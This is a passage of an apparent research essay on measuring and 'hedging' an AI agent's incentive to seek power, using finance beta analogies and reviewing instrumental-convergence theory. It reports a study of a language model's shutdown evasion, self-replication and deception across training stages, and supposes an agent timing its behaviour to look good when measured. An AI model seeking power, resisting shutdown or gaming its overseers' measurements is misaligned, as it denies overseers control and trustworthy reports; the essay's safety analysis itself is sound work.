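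Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two positions, X and Y, with the same four possible outcomes. An agent in X can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent in Y can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

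| Type of goal | Expected utility in X | Expected utility in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Position X gives more power to an agent that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, and Y gives more to an agent that wants a particular outcome. Averaging over goals gives a definite ranking of the two positions, but the ranking depends on how common each type of goal is in the distribution. Power may well have two factors here, the ability to prevent outcomes and the ability to bring them about.

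Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because this helps with almost any goal. Convergence predicts much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive options such as a quiet life. A single power factor is likewise more plausible if the states the designer considers range from helplessness to near-total control than if they cover only a deployed agent's ordinary choices.

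Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical and separates three claims: that some things would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and Thorstad concludes that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues establishes it.

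A hedge needs only the first claim, or more exactly the claim that the attainable utilities of many goals rise and fall together. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. A hedge already uses one, in which anything that raises a goal's attainable utility promotes that goal. In hedging terms, a goal's exposure to power can also be positive but small. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AIs may want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as states seek power without destroying all their competitors.

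Two of Thorstad's objections do cause trouble for a hedge. In the first, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the small graph with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Only harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, happen there. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If it has 100 states with independent rewards, its POWER is 0.99, compared with 0.67 in the right-hand room, so a hedge would penalize an agent for entering it even though it is harmless. The remedy is a goal distribution that gives similar states similar rewards. If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, its POWER falls to 0.5, the same as for shutdown.

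Thorstad's other objection is that reshuffled goals may not be realistic. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have valued robbing her instead, but their upbringing was never likely to produce that value, and listing more crimes they could have committed doesn't make it more likely. A designer should therefore give more weight to goals that training might plausibly produce than to other permutations.

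In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an agent's desires might be random. He finds that such an agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, acts that preserve its own desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the idea that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.) He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

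The bias towards more choices can be strong. If an agent with random desires can take one prize now or wait to choose among nine others, it waits 90 percent of the time, because the first prize has only a 10 percent chance of being the best of the ten. But the option that leaves more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Suppose an agent can either accept a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Gallow shows that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is likely to play, because most of its possible plans start with playing.

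Gallow also proves that, for any two complete plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that most agents with random goals would still gain technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that such cases involve two opposing biases. More plans begin with a step that opens up options, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then objected that comparing two particular plans is the wrong test, because nearly all the best plans could begin with improving technology even if each has only an even chance of beating any particular plan that doesn't. The commenter is right that the first step is what matters for predicting behaviour. But Gallow and the commenter both count plans, and a designer building a hedge also needs to know how much the first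 step would add to each goal's attainable utility.

### Survival, resources, information and influence

Tarsney treats survival, information and resources as forms of power. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available to it, and it could usually have got roughly the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Resources help with most aims. But this doesn't show that the three rise and fall together, and an agent may have to give up one to get another.

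Tarsney summarizes a resource model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that divides the world into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions, and the allocation determines what resources it has at the next step. If an agent can move the same resources freely between regions, they work like money, and a single factor is plausible even if different goals concern different regions. The case for one factor is weaker if each region needs its own kind of resource. Tarsney objects that results from such a model depend on its specific assumptions about the environment.

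A small example shows what happens if a designer uses one hedge for two factors. Suppose half of all goals depend only on money and half only on information. Each can be low (0.5) or high (1), which gives four states. Power is the average of the two, every goal has an exposure of exactly 1, and power explains 50 percent of the variance. For a money goal, a full hedge leaves

$$\text{money} - \frac{\text{money} + \text{information}}{2} = \frac{\text{money} - \text{information}}{2}.$$

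The hedge halves the agent's incentive to gain money and gives it an incentive to avoid information, so the agent now favors one kind of power over another instead of seeking power in general.

Adding a fifth state, in which the agent has been shut down and every goal's attainable utility is 0, raises the share of variance that power explains to 82 percent. This is weaker support for a single factor than it appears, because the increase comes entirely from survival, which all the goals share. The exposures are still 1, so the hedge is the same and the agent still avoids information.

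Influence over other people is harder to classify. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings and nobody loses any when another friend gains it. One person's gain in power reduces another's only when they want different things and won't defer. Gallow adds that a future without humans might offer an agent fewer choices, because other decision-makers tend to create choices. So influence could rise and fall with an agent's other forms of power in one setting but not in another.

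Schaul and colleagues found regularities across value functions, which is some direct evidence of shared structure. Turner and colleagues cite these regularities as a sign that some states are valuable for many goals. But two of the three factors in Schaul and colleagues' four-room grid seemed to encode the agent's room, which matters for many goals but isn't a measure of power.

### The spectrum test

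To test directly for a common factor, a designer can choose realistic goals and the states the agent may face, then compute the attainable utility of every goal in every state. The designer then subtracts each goal's average over the states and divides by its standard deviation, so that goals with large swings don't dominate. Each principal component of the resulting table explains a share of the variance, and the list of these shares is the spectrum.

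Even unrelated goals will produce some components that look large by chance. To estimate how large, the designer can randomly shuffle each goal's values across the states, which removes any systematic correlation between goals, and recompute the spectrum. The designer repeats this many times and counts a component as shared only if it explains more variance than almost all of its shuffled counterparts.

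| Result | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| One shared component, with positive weights on nearly all goals and scores that closely track power | Use a single hedge |
| One shared component, with large weights of both signs | Not treat it as power |
| Several shared components | Consider a separate hedge for each |
| No shared component | Not hedge, and perhaps use an impact penalty, which doesn't need a common factor |

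The size of the largest share matters less than one might expect. If $N$ goals have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, power explains

$$\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho$$

of the variance, or roughly $\rho$ when there are many goals. In the stock market, the first component explains only about 29 percent of the variation in rescaled returns, and hedging still works well because what is left is mostly specific to each company. A second shared component is more worrying, because a single hedge can turn it into a bet, as it did with money and information.

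The test is also worth running with and without states in which the agent has been shut down. If the common factor disappears without them, survival is useful for all the goals, but they may have little else in common. The designer should also check the agent's own goal separately, since a factor can be strong on average even if that goal barely depends on it, as with goal a in the earlier example with four goals and four states.

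None of the toy examples clearly supports a single hedge. The four-state example has a dominant component with weights of both signs, Pac-Man has three components of similar size, and money and information remain separate factors even when survival hides the difference. These examples are too small to show what larger environments are like, but they show that the theorems on power-seeking are compatible with several factors. Until someone runs the test on realistic goals and states, a designer should plan for more than one hedge.

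## Estimating power and a goal's exposure to it

In the toy examples so far, we could work out every goal's attainable utility by hand. In a realistic environment, the designer has to estimate power from a sample of goals, and any error in the estimate carries over to the hedge ratio. The estimation has five steps:

1. Choose a goal distribution.
2. Draw a sample of goals from it.
3. Compute or learn each goal's attainable utility in every chosen state.
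4. Average over the goals to get the power of each state.
5. Regress the attainable utility of the agent's own goal on power.

### Sampling goals with POWERplay

Software for the first four steps already exists, so a designer would only have to add the regression. POWERplay, an open-source Python toolkit from Gladstone AI, estimates POWER in small grids. It gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1, finds the best policy for those rewards, repeats this for many sets of rewards and averages the results. Harris, who works at Gladstone, used it on a maze with 31 cells.

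The results depend on how far ahead the agent looks. The cells with the most POWER were the junctions of the maze for a short-sighted agent and those near the centre for a far-sighted one. The designer should therefore use the agent's own discount factor, and even a small error in it can matter. When Harris put two agents in the maze and didn't let them share a cell, one could trap the other in a dead-end corridor. This option began to raise the trapping agent's POWER fairly abruptly once the discount factor passed a certain level.

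Adding agents also makes the calculation much larger. Two agents in 31 cells have 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and a third would make it 29,791. The usual method, value iteration, repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours until the values settle. With 961 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, a thousand rounds take about 5 million calculations per goal, which is easy for a computer. In environments as large as SafeLife, the designer has to train a neural network instead, as Turner and colleagues did for their auxiliary goal.

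The goals Harris uses are also rather unnatural. Each joint state has its own random reward, so whenever one agent moves, the other faces a new set of rewards across the whole maze. Harris describes the conclusions as "grounded in anecdotal examples".

The number of goals needed depends on how small a difference in power the designer wants to detect and whether both states are evaluated with the same goals. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent can settle in the better of two squares, attainable utility has a standard deviation of about 0.24 across goals. An average over 100 goals then has a standard error of about 0.024, which is small enough to distinguish this state from a dead end, where power is 0.17 lower. But if an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can move back and forth between two states, their power differs by at most 0.01. To estimate this difference with a standard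 error of 0.001, the designer would need about 110,000 goals per state if each state had its own goals, but only 100 if both states shared them. For each goal, attainable utility also differs by at most 0.01 between the two states, so most of the sampling error cancels out when the goals are shared.

### How noise distorts the exposure

Suppose measured power is $\hat{P}(s) = P(s) + u(s)$, where $u$ is a random error unrelated to true power and to the agent's goal. The error doesn't change the covariance in the regression formula, but it adds to the variance in the denominator:

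$$\hat{b}_R = \frac{\text{Cov}(A_R, P)}{\text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(u)} = b_R \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(u)}.$$

The last fraction is the reliability of the power measure. With a reliability of 0.8, the designer estimates a true exposure of 1.6 as 1.28, so a "full" hedge leaves an exposure of 0.32. A check with the same power estimates wouldn't detect this remaining exposure, because the hedged goal has zero covariance with *measured* power. The designer has to check the hedge against power estimates from a new sample of goals.

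To see how many goals this takes, suppose each goal's attainable utility is the sum of the power factor and an unrelated part specific to that goal. Suppose also that power explains 30 percent of the variance in attainable utility, similar to the share of a typical stock's return variance explained by the market.

| Goals in the sample | Reliability | Estimate of a true exposure of 1.6 | Exposure left after the hedge |
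|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.56 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 1.60 | 0.004 |

If calculating attainable utilities for a large sample of goals takes too much compute, the designer can correct the estimate instead. Two separate samples of goals give two power estimates with independent errors, so the covariance between them equals the variance of true power. Using this covariance as the denominator removes the bias.

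The agent's own goal shouldn't be in the sample. If the goal doesn't depend on power but is one of ten goals in the average, it appears on both sides of the regression, and under the same assumptions its estimated exposure is about 0.22 instead of 0. With a hundred goals, the error shrinks to about 0.02.

Errors that all goals share are harder to deal with. If one neural network estimates the values of every goal, it may overrate the same states for all of them. When the estimated values for the agent's goal have exactly the same errors as measured power, the estimated exposure moves towards 1. At a reliability of 0.8, a true exposure of 1.6 appears as 1.48, and −0.4 appears as −0.12. Adding more goals doesn't help, because the shared error doesn't average out. A separate network for the agent's own goal would help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

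### Shrinking betas

Investors have nearly the opposite problem. They know the return on an index almost exactly, but a share's return also depends heavily on news about the company, so its estimated beta is noisy. The highest estimates are partly due to chance. In the early 1970s, the economist Marshall Blume found that extreme betas tended to be closer to 1 in the following period. A common rule based on this finding takes two thirds of the estimate and adds one third, which turns 1.6 into 1.4.

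Oldrich Vasicek's method, from 1973, shrinks uncertain estimates more than precise ones:

$$b_{\text{adjusted}} = w\,\hat{b} + (1-w)\,\bar{b}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}.$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the average beta, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true betas across shares, and SE is the standard error of the estimate. If betas average 1 and $\tau$ is 0.3, an estimate of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.4 becomes 1.22. With a standard error of 0.1, it becomes 1.54.

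These simple methods work well. Hollstein, Prokopczuk and Wese Simen (2019), in *Estimating beta*, compared many estimators on the entire US stock market over more than 50 years. Simple shrinkage and daily returns weighted toward recent days predicted future betas best. More elaborate adjustments, such as corrections for economic conditions, typically had very high errors, and portfolios hedged with them weren't market-neutral.

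*Estimating Stock Market Betas via Machine Learning* (Drobetz, Hollstein and colleagues, 2024) found that machine learning had the lowest forecasting and hedging errors. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best overall. Past betas were still among the most important predictors, along with company size and how heavily a share is traded.

Shrinkage also applies to agents if the designer estimates an exposure from only a few states or has noisy values for the agent's own goal. The target of 1 is even better justified than in finance, since exposures average exactly 1 over the goal distribution. But shrinkage can worsen the bias from noisy power estimates. Blume's rule lowers the estimate of 1.28 to 1.19, which leaves 0.41 of the true exposure unhedged instead of 0.32. The designer should therefore correct for reliability before shrinking.

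The designer could give more weight to states the agent is likely to visit, much as a beta estimate can give more weight to recent days. A version of the machine-learning approach also seems feasible. The designer would compute exposures for many goals, train a model to predict them from features such as the number of steps a goal requires, and test the resulting hedges on new states.

### Which goals belong in the average

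All these corrections assume that the designer has chosen the right goal distribution. Finance has a similar problem with the market portfolio. Roll (1977), in *A critique of the asset pricing theory's tests*, argued that a valid test of the theory behind beta requires complete knowledge of the true market portfolio, which includes every asset. Nobody can observe this portfolio, since it would include houses and people's future earnings as well as shares. Researchers use a share index instead, and Prono, in *Market Proxies, Correlation, and Relative Mean-Variance Efficiency*, finds that ignoring the resulting mismeasurement biases tests towards rejecting the theory.

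Roll's critique doesn't stop investors from hedging against the S&P 500, because they can measure and sell that particular index. A designer can likewise hedge against any average they can compute. The critique matters once the designer claims that the agent is neutral to power in general. In the four-state example, changing the goal weights reverses most of the results:

| Goal | Exposure with equal weights | Exposure with 70 percent weight on goal a and 10 percent on each other goal |
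|---|---|---|
| a | −0.4 | 1.54 |
| b | 1.2 | 0 |
| c | 1.6 | −0.38 |
| d | 1.6 | −0.38 |

The state {b, c, d} is the second most powerful with equal weights but the least powerful with the new weights, because the agent can't reach a from there. A larger sample would make the estimate for each set of weights more precise, but it can't show which weights are right. The best a designer can do is repeat the regression with several plausible goal distributions and distrust a hedge ratio that varies widely between them.

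### Empowerment

Another option is to measure power without any goals. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed measuring how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. They treat the agent's next $n$ actions as a message and its sensor reading after them as the message received:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits that the later reading reveals about the actions. The maximum of $I$ over all ways of choosing the actions is the channel capacity from communication theory. If an agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives, its empowerment is zero.

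Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. In the village with the railway station, a person at the station can be in any of five places an hour later, counting the station itself, so one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits. At home it is 1 bit, because the person can only stay or walk to the station. At the beach, the museum and the depot it is 0, because the person can't leave. Empowerment therefore doesn't distinguish being stuck in a good place from being stuck in a bad one, whereas POWER is higher at the beach than at the depot.

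The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. Salge and colleagues describe a maze where an agent has five actions per step, so there are $5^n$ possible sequences of $n$ actions, which is 3,125 for five steps and nearly 10 million for ten. If outcomes are random, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which usually starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those with the most distinctive outcomes. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), this is too slow for a robot to run while operating.

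The shortcut of assuming that the agent picks every action with equal probability can underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but equal probabilities give only 0.08 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a better approximation, which treats the effects of small changes in the agent's actions as linear and adds random noise to its sensors. A standard formula then gives the capacity.

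Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon $n$. In the village, home has less empowerment than the station at one step but the same at two. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, however large $n$ gets, so choosing a long horizon doesn't solve the problem.

They also point out that empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose a traveller chooses between two stopovers and ends up in one of two cities. In one version, the stopover determines the city, while in the other, the traveller can choose both freely. Empowerment is 1 bit after one step and 1 bit after two steps in both versions, although the second offers more control. Measuring control over the whole route instead of the last state gives 1 bit for the first version and 2 bits for the second.

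But even this version counts options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a person with four possible goals, seven switches that don't affect any of them, and three steps to act. If a robot lets the switches work but blocks all the goals, the person's empowerment is 9 bits. If it freezes the switches and makes every goal attainable, empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

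The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome in these environments is a possible goal, so they contain no useless switches. Empowerment and a score that rises with the average chance of achieving a goal had a rank correlation of 0.58, so they ordered about 79 percent of pairs of states the same way. Agreement declined in larger environments.

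Empowerment also fits poorly into a straight-line regression because it is a logarithm. Going from one outcome to ten adds 3.3 bits, and so does going from ten to a hundred, although the second change adds far less power. A designer could use empowerment to roughly check power estimates, but shouldn't subtract it instead of those estimates.

### Agents that don't play optimally

Attainable utility assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say a person buying a ticket has the power to win.

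They illustrate the problem with an agent that can go left or right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two final states. The right has three, but each of two can be reached only by one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$, so the agent will almost certainly never find them. With uniform random rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that knows of only one final state on the right can expect just 1/2 there. A hedge based on POWER would penalize the right side more, even though this agent is better off on the left.

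They solve this by replacing the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. An agent that starts out acting at random has a power of 1/2 by this measure. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy final states, and would reach 5/6 if it ever found all five. Because power changes as the agent learns, even though the environment stays the same, the designer has to keep updating the estimate.

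*Active Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A designer should probably estimate both. A hedge is meant to change the agent's incentives, which depend on what the agent believes it can do, but the damage the agent can cause depends on what it can actually do.

A note added in 2023 to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post on the theory of POWER, calls the theory "practically irrelevant to alignment". The reasons given are that real policies aren't optimal and that reward functions aren't goals, but mainly serve to update an agent's network during training. If that is right, a designer can calculate exactly how much a reward function depends on power and still not know how much the trained agent depends on it.

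### What behaviour can't reveal

A designer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't always infer it from the agent's behaviour, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this problem partial identifiability and have worked out which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of behaviour unchanged.

In the village, suppose a person gets a reward of 1 for each hour at the beach, plus $w$ times the power of wherever they are. A positive $w$ means they value power for itself, and a negative $w$ means they dislike it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to go to the beach for every $w$ between −2 and 2. Above 2, the best plan is to wait at the station forever, and below −2, it is to go to the depot. Seeing someone take the train to the beach therefore doesn't show whether they like power, dislike it or don't care about it.

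The three possibilities need quite different hedges, because the exposure is 0.51 for $w = -1$, 1 for $w = 0$ and 1.49 for $w = 1$. Even with unlimited data on this person's trips and no measurement error, the designer couldn't tell which is right.

Changing the environment can help the designer estimate $w$. If the railway closes the line to the beach, a person at home who values power will go to the station and stay there, while one who dislikes power will take the train to the depot. Each test like this rules out some values of $w$, but the designer can't always run one safely, because the most informative tests offer the agent power that its task doesn't require.

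Potential shaping changes attainable utilities but not the best policy, so two agents could behave identically in every environment and still have different calculated exposures. In the village, the designer can rule this out by considering only reward functions that depend on the current state, because a shaping term would also depend on the next state. The uncertainty about $w$ would remain, because a reward for power also depends only on the current state.

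## How the factor and the exposures change

A designer may use a hedge ratio for months after measuring it. In that time, the designer may revise the goal distribution, the environment may gain or lose states, training may change the agent, the agent may start to plan further ahead, and other agents may arrive. Any of these changes can make an accurate hedge ratio wrong, or even reverse the sign of the correct one.

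### Goals and available states

Putting 70 percent of the weight on goal a reversed the sign of most exposures in the four-state example, but a much smaller shift is enough to cause trouble. If goal a has weight $w$ and the other three goals share the rest equally, goal a's covariance with power is proportional to

$$\frac{7}{6}w - \frac{5}{12}.$$

Goal a's exposure is −0.4 at equal weights, where its weight is $w = 0.25$. The exposure rises to zero at $w = 5/14$, or about 0.36, and is positive at any higher weight.

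A designer may have good reasons to revise the weights. For example, if the average covers goals that training might plausibly produce, a new kind of training task may call for new goals. When the weights change, the hedge ratio has to change too. With 70 percent of the weight on goal a, goal c has an exposure of −0.38, so the old hedge ratio of 1.6 would leave an exposure of −1.98 and make the agent strongly averse to power.

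Exposures also depend on which states are in the regression:

| States in the regression | Goal a | Goal b | Goals c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Without {b, c, d} | 0 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| The original four plus shutdown | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the shutdown state, power and every goal's attainable utility are zero. Including this state reverses the sign of goal a's exposure, so a designer who forgets that the agent can be switched off would reward an agent with goal a for gaining power instead of penalizing it.

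A goal's exposure can change when its attainable utility stays the same in every state. Suppose the railway starts running trains from the beach back to the station. The beach lover gains nothing from this, but someone at the beach can now reach the museum. At a discount factor of 0.9, power at the beach rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the beach goal's exposure rises from 1 to 1.14, and the museum goal's exposure falls from 1 to 0.86. A designer who monitored only the agent's own goal would miss the change.

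### The planning horizon

As in Harris's maze, power shifts from local junctions to central positions when an agent looks further ahead. To see how this changes exposures, suppose there are six outcomes, each the target of one of six equally weighted goals. From a junction, the agent can settle in either of two outcomes after one step. From a hub, it can settle in any of the other four, but only after two steps. The regression also includes shutdown, where power is zero.

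A goal's attainable utility, averaged per step, is 1 if the agent can reach the outcome in one step and $\gamma$ if it needs two. Power is therefore 2/6 at the junction and $4\gamma/6$ at the hub, so power is higher at the hub when $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

| Discount factor | Power at the junction | Power at the hub | Exposure of the two junction goals | Exposure of the four hub goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
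| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

A full hedge for a short-sighted agent with a hub goal subtracts nothing. If the agent later plans with a discount factor of 0.9, its whole exposure of 1.44 is unhedged. An agent with a junction goal would instead be over-hedged, since a hedge ratio of 3 would now leave an exposure of −2.88. A designer who trains an agent to handle longer tasks should therefore expect to measure its exposure again, even if its goal and environment stay the same.

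### Other agents

Harris's most interesting experiments add a second agent. One agent, which stands for a human, learns first. The other stands for an AI that learns so much faster that the human seems to stand still. Harris measures their POWER in four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
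4. Repeat this for many pairs, and average what each agent earns from every starting position.

The human's POWER is the average reward from policies that were optimal before the AI learned anything. A human who could adapt might do better, so this isn't strictly average attainable utility. The AI's POWER is the usual measure, with the human treated as part of the environment.

The first test used two agents on a three-by-three grid. Each agent could be in any cell, which gave 81 joint states. The agents could share a cell and couldn't block each other, but they still affected each other because rewards depended on both positions.

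When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWER was identical in every joint state. The human had slightly more POWER with the human in a corner and the AI in the centre (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). An AI that shares the human's goal and adapts better than the human makes good use of the central position on the human's behalf.

When the goals were independent, the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5. The human now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, while the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. So two agents with unrelated goals can still compete over positions, which Harris calls instrumental misalignment by default.

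To find out how similar the goals have to be, Harris gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The probability of identical rewards equals the correlation between the agents' rewards. The correlation between their POWER rose from −0.5 and reached zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2. Another way of making goals partly similar could give a different threshold.

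Harris also warns that a correlation between rewards is not a useful measure of alignment for real applications. Suppose a person's rewards for 100 states run from 1 to 100. An AI has the same rewards, except that it gets 101 in the state the person likes least. The correlation is 0.94, but an AI that goes to its highest-reward state leaves the person in their worst one.

These results show that the definition of a hedge must specify whose power it covers. If the AI's goals are unrelated to the human's, states where the AI has little power tend to be good for the human, so a hedge that discourages the AI from seeking power will often help both safety and the human's prospects. If the goals are identical, the same hedge discourages the AI from entering states that are good for the human. Since the AI's POWER in the small grid hardly depends on the human's position, a hedge based on it would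 be almost the same whether the human is in the centre or stuck in a corner.

The effect of a second agent also depends on the rules of the environment. Harris repeated the experiment with independent goals in the maze of 31 cells, with and without a rule that the agents can't share a cell:

| Planning horizon | Correlation of POWER when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
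| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents less opposed, because each now had a reason to keep its distance from the other. It also changed which states were better for the human. In one pair of states, the human stood in the same place while the AI was either next to it in a corridor or at a junction further away. Without the rule, the human's POWER was higher with the AI next to it (0.680) than with the AI at the junction (0.653). Under the rule, it was lower with the AI next to it (0.640) than with the AI at the junction (0.651).

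For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse because the AI's POWER was now highest in the states where it could trap the human in the dead-end corridor. This advantage appears abruptly, somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9, so gradual changes in an agent's horizon may cause sudden changes in its power. A designer who tests only a few discount factors could miss them.

### Changes during training

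Most of these examples assume that the agent pursues its reward function optimally, so they can't show how an agent changes as it learns. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for such changes in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths or coding answer is right.

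They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios, which test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the tested behaviour.

| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
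| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

More than half of the rise from 25.0 to 46.1 percent happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly noise, since it is only six responses above the rate after preference training, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on just 55 percent of responses at that point. The later decline is better supported, because it continued over several copies and the two judges agreed on 88 percent of the final model's responses. A larger model from the same family also showed less of this behaviour at the end of training (22.4 percent) than after supervised fine-tuning (35.5 percent), though Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between.

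They suggest that checking maths and code gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. But the model may still have the underlying tendency and just be less likely to express such reasoning. Another possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per response. If the later copies reasoned at greater length, more of their responses would have stopped before describing any plan.

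A hedge based on one measurement can be badly out of date by the end of training. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's exposure to power was 1 after supervised fine-tuning and then changed in proportion to these rates. A hedge ratio of 1 would have been too weak at the peak, leaving an exposure of 0.84, and too strong at the end, leaving an exposure of −0.53.

The study doesn't show that exposure changed in this way, because it measured what the model wrote, not its attainable utility or power. A model can depend heavily on power without writing about it, or describe a plan to avoid shutdown because the scenario prompts it to. The kind of reward stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, so an exposure calculated from the reward function would not have reflected any of the rise and fall in behaviour.

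### Exposures that investors create themselves

Hedge funds' exposures change quickly, mostly because of the funds' own actions. In *On the High-Frequency Dynamics of Hedge Fund Risk Exposures*, Patton and Ramadorai (2011) studied 14,194 funds from 1994 to 2009. Using monthly data, they found significant changes in exposure for 12 percent of the funds. Adding daily data raised this to 22 percent, which means many changes were too fast to show up in monthly data.

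They also estimated why the betas of long/short share funds changed. Changes in the funds' holdings accounted for 73 percent of the variation, changes in the betas of the shares themselves for 17 percent, and the two changing together for the rest. Moving to other states is to an agent what changing holdings is to a fund. If an agent in the four-state example stops visiting {b, c, d}, the relevant exposure for goal a changes from −0.4 to 0, although the environment stays the same. A designer should therefore record where the agent goes as well as how the environment changes.

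Patton and Ramadorai found that funds' exposures were highest at the start of the month and lowest just before the funds reported their returns. This could be a harmless result of short-lived contracts expiring, or it could be window dressing. An AI agent that knows when its designer will measure its exposure might produce a similar pattern, so some measurements should come at unpredictable times.

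The worst case for a hedge is a common factor that appears only after the designer has checked for one. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2007), in *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, describe how Russia's default in August 1998 changed many correlations "overnight from 0 to 1". They compare this to phase-locking in physics, where separate motions suddenly synchronize.

Something similar happened to market-neutral share funds in August 2007. Many had almost no beta, but they lost heavily on August 7 and 8 while the stock market rose slightly. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, this strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short an equal amount of those that did better.

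| Date in August 2007 | Simulated return without extra borrowing | With leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With leverage of 8 to 1, the strategy lost over a quarter of its capital in three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. It ended the week down only 1.72 percent. Funds that sold their positions on Wednesday or Thursday to limit risk missed at least part of the recovery.

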